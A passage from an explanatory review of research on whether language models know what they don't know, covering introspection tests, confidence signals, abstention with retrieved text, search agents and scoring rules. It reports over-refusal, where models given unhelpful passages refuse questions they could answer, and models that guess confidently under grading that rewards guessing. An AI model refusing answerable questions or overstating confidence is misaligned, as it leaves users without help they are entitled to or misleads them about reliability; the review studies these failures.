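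The AUROCs were also low. The reported figures imply that a model's own activations scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions when averaged over layers, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. Ashuach and colleagues expected low scores because models tend to disagree on questions near the edge of what they know. Still, this private signal would give a system little help on the questions where it needs information about one particular model.

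The advantage might not be entirely private, either. Each model's activations may most clearly represent the features of a question that affect its own performance, such as the historical period the question is about. An outside observer with a detailed enough representation of the question could then recover the same information. The experiment rules this out only for the outside models the researchers tried.

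The pattern across layers supports the idea that the signal comes from memory. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end. One would expect this if the early layers process the words of the question and later layers retrieve facts learned in training.

For maths problems, the researchers found no advantage even where the models disagreed. Their explanation is that a problem's difficulty depends mostly on its structure, which any model can process, whereas whether a model knows where a minor painter was born depends on what it happened to learn. The maths result is stronger for MATH, where each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, than for GSM1K, where they disagreed on 142 to 216.

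These findings are compatible with Cheang and colleagues' account. If the private signal reflects whether a model has retrieved a memory, it can predict success on many factual questions and still fail to detect the error about Obama's birthplace. Xiao and colleagues' result also holds for practical purposes, because a small advantage on a fifth of the questions barely changes the overall AUROC.

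### What introspection would require

Research on introspection looks for private information in a model's reports about its own behavior and internal states. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), define introspection as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states instead of its training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes their test. Two models train on the same records of how one of them behaves, then both predict that model's behavior in new cases. If that model predicts itself better than the other model does, it is probably using information beyond the records.

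Binder and colleagues found such an advantage, but Ashuach and colleagues point out that it was often limited to simple tasks. Later results were mixed. *Would this change your answer?* applied the test to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and found no advantage for either. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model explained Llama's behavior better than Llama did, but one other pair of models showed an own-model advantage on one task.

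*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports evidence for self-knowledge. Its experiments used a model's explanation of an answer to predict how the model would respond to an altered version of the question. The model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The paper treats this as evidence of privileged access. A simpler possibility is that the same training shaped both the explanation and the later response, and the model did not examine itself.

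Lindsey sets stricter conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. Suppose a model reports that it is highly confident that a library card costs £5. The report would have to meet four conditions:

- It is accurate, so the model really is in a state of high confidence.
- It depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The dependence is internal, so the model doesn't work out its confidence by reading its own answer.
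- The model has an internal representation of its own confidence, and the report draws on it.

Many confidence measures wouldn't meet these conditions. P(True), for example, has a model judge an answer that appears in its prompt, so the model can judge its own answer the same way it would judge anyone else's. The resulting score may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of introspection in Lindsey's sense.

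To test for introspection, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of several Claude models. He told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and did not directly demonstrate the fourth condition.

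Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models might notice something unusual without recognising that it was inside them. They repeated the experiment with open models and added trials that changed only the prompt, using sentences such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B could tell injected concepts from undisturbed trials, but it also reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When it could choose between an injection, a change to the text and no change, its answers were close to chance. The researchers had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, so the result may not apply to it.

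Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which a model sees sentences with labels derived from its own activations and has to label new ones. The sentences describe actions that may be unethical, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her" instead of "I loved her". Earlier researchers had taken success as a sign that the model could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of the input words, before any layer of the model had processed them. These classifiers did about as well as the model, so the task didn't require access to the model's internal states.

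In another version, the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before using them to choose which pattern of activations to track. The pattern no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. This shows that the models had been relying on meaning. It is weaker evidence that they can't introspect at all, because a model might be able to report its confidence but not a pattern with no meaning.

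Singh and colleagues argue more broadly that private information is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, including labeling a film review as positive, but nobody would say that a model doing this is examining its own representation of the review. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the first and can fail separately from it. If only the second process failed, the model might give a right answer with too much or too little confidence. Showing that a model has such a process would require evidence about its internal mechanisms as well as its behavior.

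### Training a model to use the signal

Self-knowledge in the narrower sense requires a signal that predicts correct answers, contains private information and affects what the model does. It doesn't require a separate monitoring process. No experiment described so far has shown all three properties in the same signal. Ashuach and colleagues found private information but didn't test whether the models use it, and they suggest activation steering as a next step. As described earlier, steering changed how often Gemma abstained but barely helped it choose which questions to answer.

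Cheang and colleagues tried to train Llama to refuse questions that it would otherwise get wrong. In the training data, they paired 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, compared with 29.5% of those it had answered correctly before the training.

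When the researchers trained the model on associated errors instead, it refused 33% of new ones. Training can therefore teach a model to act on an internal signal, but the model then misses most of the errors that the signal doesn't detect.

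## What does retrieved text do to a model's confidence and willingness to abstain?

Researchers measured most of these internal signals while models answered from memory. In a RAG system, the model also reads the retrieved passages, which change its activations, answer probabilities and stated confidence. A confidence threshold that works well without passages may therefore work badly when they are added.

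Suppose the library's model answers "I don't know" when asked, without retrieved text, what a replacement card costs. With the 2019 notice in the prompt, it may answer "£2" with high confidence. With only a notice about parking, it could abstain again or make up a price. The outcome depends on what the passages contain, how the developer words the prompt, and which model is used.

### Sufficient context and abstention

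In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of sufficient context, meaning text with enough information for a definite answer, and sorted questions by whether their text was sufficient. The answer must be plausible, meaning of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be correct. A system can therefore apply the definition to a live question without knowing the correct answer.

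Small details can determine whether a text is sufficient to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

To label questions automatically, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro read each question with its retrieved text and judge whether the text was sufficient. On 115 cases that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched the human labels 81% of the time, but a live system can't run that check because it doesn't have the correct answer.

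The researchers then compared how often three leading models of 2024 abstained with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Abstained without text | Abstained with text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the prompt may make a model more confident. But a developer would want some of the fall in abstention. Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, where the retrieved text came from web pages chosen to support the answers. The text was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that abstained only when the text was insufficient would have had a similar rate, 22.6%.

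Errors are better evidence of misplaced confidence. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, the models performed as follows:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

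With insufficient context, Gemini answered about 21 of 52 questions wrongly and GPT-4o about 8. The models often answered when they should have abstained, but we can't tell how many of these errors the text caused without a comparison run in which they answer the same questions from memory.

On larger sets of questions, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time even when the context was insufficient. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model combined a fact from the text with one it remembered. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played on a television series. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to recall the role.

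The rate was much lower on the hand-labelled cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the answers would depend on the text. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore discard many right answers on one set of questions and few on another.

### Adding sufficiency to confidence

Because neither signal was enough alone, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own answer:

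P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)))

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the researchers fitted a, b and c to graded answers. For open models, they measured confidence as P(True), based on 20 sampled answers to each question. That many calls to commercial models would be expensive, so for those they used the probability the model gave for its best answer. The system abstains when the result falls below a cutoff, so it can still answer with insufficient context if confidence is high.

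On HotpotQA, this made the answers given more accurate, by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B at its most selective settings and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. A judgment of the text can therefore add information that the model's confidence lacks, even though the model has read the same text.

Gemma showed no gain on Musique, whose questions require combining several facts. The fitted value of c was 0, so the formula gave sufficiency no weight. Gemma got only 18.4% of these questions right, and the researchers think its own confidence already identified most of the predictable errors.

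The researchers also tried to train Mistral 7B to abstain. On Musique, retrieved text had lowered its abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8%. They trained it on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. The trained model abstained on 2.2% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples, which taught it to answer, probably outweighed those 400.

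### Passages that don't contain the answer

Later experiments controlled what the passages contained, and some found the opposite effect on abstention. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, first asked models each question repeatedly without passages to find out which answers they knew. They then added ten passages that ranked highly in a search but didn't help answer the question. With these passages, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35.5% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory, which the researchers call over-refusal.

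| Passages in the prompt | Answerable questions refused | Accuracy when it answered | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.1% | 0.245 |
| Ten unhelpful | 35.5% | 16.8% | 0.325 |
| One helpful, nine unhelpful | 0% | 86.3% | 0.079 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better, and a system that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. By this measure, the model's confidence was barely useful without passages. It was worse than a constant 50% when the model was given ten unhelpful passages, and good once a single helpful passage was present.

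When given only unhelpful passages, the models more often refused questions they could have answered, and they were also more overconfident in the answers they did give. Refusal and low confidence are therefore not interchangeable, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o's confidence explained only a modest share of its abstentions.

Fasolino (2026) reports an even more extreme result in *In RAG We Trust?*, which tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions, some of them repeated, for a total of 147 runs in each condition. The model was right in 83.7% of runs without any passages, but abstained in every run when given three true but off-topic passages.

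This is mostly due to the prompt. When passages were included, the model was instructed to answer only from them and otherwise reply "Not enough information". Without passages, it was instructed to use its own knowledge. The model followed both instructions, so its abstentions are weak evidence about whether the off-topic text changed its confidence. However, they do show that the instruction to answer only from the passages can make the model abstain on questions it can answer from memory. For example, when asked without passages which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, the model correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers". When given passages from an ordinary search, which didn't contain the answer, it replied "Not enough information".

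In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) required models to give an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. In one test, they gave two models with 8 billion parameters a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence and made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right, lowering the AUROC by 8.6% for one model and 15.7% for the other.

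Liu and colleagues conclude that models can become falsely certain simply because of how much information they are given. However, their prompts always included the right answer, so the test doesn't show that irrelevant text raises confidence when the model has nothing else. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model had only irrelevant text and could refuse to answer. These differences may be enough to explain why confidence rose in Liu's experiment and refusals rose in Zhou's.

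Models also differ in how retrieved text affects their confidence. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability that models assigned to their chosen option in medical multiple-choice questions. Phi-3.5 (3.8 billion parameters) gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.51 without documents and at least 0.80 with three irrelevant ones. Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 0.27 in both cases. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so Llama's stability may only mean that this way of measuring its confidence didn't work.

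The effect of model size is less clear, because Joren and colleagues tested large commercial models, while most later experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and different prompts. Even among Joren and colleagues' models, size did not reliably predict abstention. Gemini 1.5 Flash abstained on 73.1% of the hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, compared with 50.0% for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

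### Training a model to refuse

Training can reduce over-refusal, but Zhou and colleagues found that the effect depends on what the training examples contain. R-tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong from memory. When the prompt contained ten unhelpful passages, R-tuning raised Qwen's over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%.

A second method put unhelpful passages into the training examples and trained the model to answer anyway when it could answer without them. Over-refusal fell to 27.0%, and the share of questions that ended in a right answer or a proper refusal rose from 29.0% to 62.0%. But the training also made the model rely less on helpful passages. With one helpful passage among ten, it refused 17.1% of the questions it should have answered, while the untrained model refused none.

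Better refusals didn't reliably come with better calibration. A version of the model trained only on examples with helpful passages never refused, yet its Brier score when given ten unhelpful passages was 0.204, slightly better than the 0.216 of the version that refused most sensibly.

The researchers then measured the model's uncertainty both with and without the passages. If the model was certain enough without them, the system could rely on the model's memory instead of refusing because of bad passages. On prompts with ten unhelpful passages and no helpful one, this lowered the untrained model's over-refusal to 28.2%, compared with 77.0% when the system used only the uncertainty measured with passages.

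### A fluent passage with a false answer

A model can often detect that an answer is missing, but there are far fewer signs that an answer in a well-written passage is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested both cases on the same questions, using three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt contained five passages that matched the question but lacked the answer. In the other, one of the five passages had originally contained the answer, but Setiawan replaced it with a false one. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, he changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

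The prompt included an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but an average of 41.6% when one passage contained a planted false answer. They repeated the false answer in 63% of those responses.

The problem was worse for simple questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 74.3% of the Natural Questions with a false passage, but 27.9% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one name in HotpotQA often breaks the chain of facts needed for the answer, so the model detects an inconsistency.

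He compared five ways of handling false passages. The last column gives the share of correct answers each method lost when all the passages were good, counting only questions a model got right with the abstention instruction.

| Method | Answered despite the false passage | Correct answers lost with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% by definition |
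| Instruction to reason first, then decide | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the answer from memory differs | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Having the models reason first helped little, because they reasoned about whether the passages contained enough information, and the false passage did. The last two methods compare the retrieved text with the model's memory if the model states at least 50% confidence in that memory. They catch more false passages but also reject many true ones, because when the two conflict, the memory is often wrong. Correcting such memories is one of the main reasons to use RAG.

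Setiawan counts every answer given with a false passage as a failure, which is a severe standard. Nothing else in the prompt contradicted the false passage, and the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions correctly from memory. A careful person with the same five passages and no other information would probably also have named Anne Archer. The experiment does show that an instruction to abstain can't protect a system from false documents, because a model can follow it just by checking that the passages contain an answer.

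Liu and colleagues tested prompts with a visible conflict, placing two passages with a false answer beside one with the right answer. This damaged calibration more than any other kind of passage they tried. The models chose one of the competing answers, but their average confidence stayed close to its level with the right passage alone.

Liu and colleagues propose that in such cases a model should ignore irrelevant passages, and answer from memory if no passage helps or if the passages conflict. The rule about conflicts is questionable. If the library's 2019 notice gives £2 and the current price list gives £5, the model's memory may hold neither figure, but the dates on the documents would show which one is current.

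Even so, it helped to train the models on about 2,000 examples that followed the rules, in which the model judged each passage before giving an answer and a confidence. Calibration error fell and AUROC rose for all four models in the study. The drop in calibration error averaged about 0.11.

Just putting the rules in the prompt achieved between a third and two thirds of the improvement in calibration, depending on the model. But it lowered the AUROC for three of the four models, for example from 0.730 to 0.697 for Qwen2.5-7B. Those models' confidence came closer to their accuracy overall but became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

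### How uncertainty should change

These experiments assume that some changes in confidence are reasonable and others are not. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) makes this assumption explicit in five axioms. Each compares a model's uncertainty about its answer from memory with its uncertainty about its answer after reading a document.

The table shows the axioms alongside the average semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B on PopQA, a set of factual questions. This version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities, so its values are on a different scale from those in the earlier library card example.

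| Answer after reading the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should | From memory | With document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Supports it | Fall | 3.79 | 3.16 |
| Same | Contradicts it | Rise | 4.10 | 3.38 |
| Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 5.09 | 3.01 |
| Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 4.19 | 3.41 |
| Same | Has nothing to do with it | Stay about the same | 3.90 | 4.32 |

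Semantic entropy fell in all four cases with a relevant document, including the two where it should have risen. The researchers tested seven uncertainty measures, some based on token probabilities and others on the similarity of ten sampled answers. None reliably satisfied the two axioms that require uncertainty to rise. Results were mixed for unrelated documents, which should leave uncertainty unchanged. With Llama 2, only two measures, both of which give more weight to important words, came close to staying level. With Mistral 7B, all seven passed on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

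The test of the two failed axioms is indirect. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the documents contradicted every wrong answer, although a real search may return a document that repeats the error or doesn't address it. The assumption is safer for documents chosen for their relevance, and with those, semantic entropy still fell from 4.83 to 3.69 when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Results were also similar when an entailment model compared the answers with the documents.

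Unrelated documents lowered Llama 2's average semantic entropy over all the PopQA questions from 4.86 to 4.37, even though entropy rose when the model kept its original answer. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. The model may have replaced varied guesses with a uniform reply. If it said ten times that the document doesn't mention the subject, those replies would count as near-perfect agreement, although the model would be no closer to knowing the answer.

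Something similar may have happened with Mistral. One measure of how much its ten answers differed fell from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with either a relevant or an unrelated one. On average, this measure therefore doesn't indicate whether the document helped.

Soudani and colleagues used the axioms to design a correction, which multiplies the measured uncertainty U:

corrected U = (1.2 − α) × U

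α = 0.05 × (old and new answers agree) + 0.05 × (document supports old answer) + 0.90 × (document supports new answer)

Each item in brackets is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the answer hasn't changed. If the document fully supports it, α is 1 and the correction cuts the uncertainty to a fifth. If the document doesn't support it, α is 0.05 and the uncertainty rises by 15%.

The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA, and by 0.06 to 0.08 on two other datasets, when a fact-checking model supplied the support scores. When the model kept a wrong answer, the correction increased how often semantic entropy rose on TriviaQA, from 36% to 50% of cases, but not on PopQA. For these wrong answers, the PopQA average had dropped from 4.10 to 3.38, and adding 15% brings it back only to 3.89. Most of the improvement probably comes from the check for support,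 which has by far the largest weight.

The axioms also assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. If the library's model guesses £10 from memory and then copies £2 from the 2019 notice, the document supports the new answer, so α is 0.90 and the correction cuts the uncertainty by 70%. The correction would satisfy the axioms but make a wrong answer look more certain.

### Search agents

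An agent that runs its own searches reads many more passages, so its confidence has more chances to rise. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that stated its confidence in each answer. The paper compared the model without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after training to use the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a program that runs code for maths problems.

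To keep the comparison fair, they measured average confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong:

| Version | Natural Questions (search) | HotpotQA (search) | AIME 2024 maths contest (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.968 |
| Prompted to use the tool | 0.901 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| Trained to use the tool | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.868 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Search also raised the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training. A user of the trained agent would therefore see fewer errors, but those errors would be even harder to spot from the model's confidence.

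Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to noise in search results and the definite feedback from running code. A program that crashes or returns an impossible number gives the model a clear sign of failure, but a top-k search gives no such sign when it fails. Training also explains part of the contrast, since the rise on Natural Questions was only 0.022 before the model was trained to search.

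Training can reduce this effect. When the researchers also rewarded the agent for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, calibration error fell by up to 68%. AUROC also improved by up to 17%, so the training did more than lower every confidence figure by the same proportion.

A test of larger models gives a more favourable view of search. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, estimate the probability of events on which people were betting in a prediction market. Each model made forecasts for 150 markets at five points in time, with and without web search. The search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date. The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

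skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A skill of 0 means the model did as well as the market, and a negative skill means it did worse. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence heavily. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.49 for a 70% forecast and 0.90 for a 95% forecast. If search had mainly made the models surer of wrong forecasts, their skill would have fallen.

Search raised the overall skill of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59, though it lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and point in time. The forecasts don't measure overconfidence separately, so search may still have made the models more overconfident while improving their accuracy enough to raise overall skill.

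Politics was an exception, with search lowering the skill of seven of the ten models. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it, a Brier score 48% worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues suggest that public web pages may lack much of the information that matters for political forecasts. An agent can still find many pages about an election, and may become more certain after reading them without learning much about who will win.

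## How should a system decide whether to answer, search or abstain?

A system that can search makes up to three decisions about each question: whether to search, whether to search again after seeing the results, and whether to answer or abstain. A first search's value depends on what the model already knows, and a further search's value depends on what the first one found and what is still missing. The decision to answer depends on both the model's knowledge and what the search found. This is probably why Joren and colleagues got better results by adding a judgment of the retrieved text to the model's confidence, and Tian and colleagues by adding retrieval measures to perplexity.

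A retrieval score exists only after a search, so it comes too late to save the cost of the first one.

### The chance of being right that justifies an answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above 0 only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If we call that threshold t, the penalty that goes with it is:

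L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints the middle penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

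The right penalty L for a wrong answer depends on the harm an error would do, so a library might choose a threshold of 0.5 for questions about its book club and a clinic 0.9 or more for questions about doses. Abstaining can also inconvenience the reader, who may then have to queue at the desk. If abstaining loses c points, the threshold drops to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.625 instead of 0.75.

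Because the rule compares confidence with a probability, it needs good calibration as well as good discrimination. In the earlier table of ten questions, four answers had a confidence above 0.75, with an average of 0.875. If those figures were accurate, giving the four answers at a penalty of 3 would earn 2 points on average. But three were right and one was wrong, so the system would earn nothing. A developer would have to calibrate a raw retrieval score against graded answers before using it in the formula.

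### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models often answer when they should abstain under this rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this partly to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The penalty for an error is then 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Nine of ten popular benchmarks in the paper's review gave no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when a search fails.

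Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They note that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, although o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, even though its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

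Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors: having the model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this lowered the models' accuracy, so a developer who cared about benchmark results would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. The experiment shows what each kind of grading would encourage developers to adopt, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from past grading.

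### Abstention in current models

Some benchmarks now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark first appeared, leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By November 2026 the highest score was 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon, although the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

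Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. From these figures we can estimate how both models would score at higher penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
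|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, by 9 points. At a penalty of 9, it would score much lower than a system that never answered, while Gemini 4 Carbon would still score higher than that system. The last two columns assume that the models wouldn't change their behavior, though a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more. The scores also may not apply to a system that puts retrieved passages in the prompt, because the benchmark tests recall.

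### Whether to search at all

The scoring rule can also be used to value a search. When the chance p of a correct answer is above the threshold t, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t). At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 97% likely to name the capital of Peru correctly has an expected score of 0.88 without searching. The maximum is 1, so a search can add at most 0.12.

If the same model has a 30% chance of knowing the library's card charge, it should abstain and score 0. Suppose a search has a 60% chance of finding the current price list, and the list would raise the chance of a right answer to 95% and the expected score to 0.80. The search is then worth 0.48 points on average. If the time and money spent on each search are worth 0.2 points, the system should search for the charge but not for the capital.

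In adaptive retrieval, a system decides whether to search for each question. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods on 500 questions from each of six datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and BM25. Eight were published systems, some of which search repeatedly while writing. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty. For these, the model first answered from memory, and a small classifier used the uncertainty of that answer to decide whether to search and answer again.

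The table shows the share of correct answers on three datasets, and the average number of searches and model calls per question on Natural Questions. "Highest token entropy" is the model's uncertainty at the least certain token in its answer. DRAGIN and the hybrid version of Rowen are two of the published systems.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Searches | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
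| Never search | 44.6% | 63.6% | 28.6% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always search | 49.6% | 61.0% | 41.0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.73 | 1.7 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 66.6% | 43.0% | 2.24 | 4.5 |
| Rowen | 49.4% | 65.6% | 35.4% | 7.27 | 55.0 |
| Ideal decision | 60.8% | 73.6% | 46.0% | 0.55 | 1.6 |

The simple measure did about as well as the elaborate systems with a fraction of the computation. With 500 questions, differences of one or two points could be due to chance. A measure based on agreement between repeated answers did slightly better on Natural Questions (51.2%), but its count of 1.6 model calls apparently excludes the calls used to generate those answers.

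On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, the best of the simple measures reached 38.4%, compared with 45.6% for DRAGIN. A method that searches at most once cannot look up the second fact after finding the first.

The ideal system in the last row searches exactly when the model's answer from memory is wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues include it to show how much room for improvement remains, but it also shows how often searching turns a right answer into a wrong one. On Natural Questions, the ideal system scored 16.2 percentage points higher than the model did from memory, so retrieved text corrected the answers to 16.2% of questions. Always searching gained only 5.0 points, so it must also have turned right answers into wrong ones on 11.2% of questions. The best uncertainty measure recovered 1.6 of those 11.2 points. On TriviaQA, searching corrected 10.0% of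 answers and made 12.6% wrong.

Answer accuracy was also weak evidence that a system detects gaps in the model's knowledge. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, but its signal for whether the model could answer from memory had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, compared with 0.71 for token entropy. DRAGIN's accuracy may instead come from better queries and repeated searches. SeaKR, which reads the model's internal states, had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

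When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and used them on another, answer accuracy usually dropped by less than 4%. Predictions of what the model knew worsened more, and the systems tended to search more often. A developer therefore can't assume that a cutoff for searching will suit a new kind of question.

### Predicting success from a retrieved document

After a search, the system can estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly with a particular document. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a method for this called CalibRAG. They prepared its training data in four steps:

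1. For each question with a known answer, they retrieved 20 documents.
2. A language model wrote a passage of advice based on each document.
3. A second model, playing the part of a user, read the advice and answered the question ten times. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers.
4. The share of right answers became the document's label. If seven of the ten were right, the label was 0.7.

They then trained a small addition to the language model that predicts this label from the query and the document before the model writes any advice. In use, CalibRAG retrieves 20 documents, ranks them by predicted success and keeps the highest-ranked one. If that document's predicted chance of success is below 0.5, the system can rewrite the query and search again. The user receives the advice and the predicted chance of success.

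Jang and colleagues also tried using rerankers' scores as confidence on HotpotQA, which tests directly whether a relevance score can do this job:

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder reranker | 0.61 | 0.477 | 35.0% |
| Language model as reranker | 0.61 | 0.248 | 38.5% |
| CalibRAG | 0.72 | 0.106 | 42.4% |

The calibration errors overstate the difference, because CalibRAG learned from graded answers and the rerankers didn't. Fitting the rerankers' scores to graded answers would probably have lowered their calibration errors considerably. It wouldn't have changed their AUROC as long as higher scores still meant higher confidence, so the AUROC gap between 0.61 and 0.72 is better evidence of the difference. Even at an AUROC of 0.72, many wrong answers rank above right ones.

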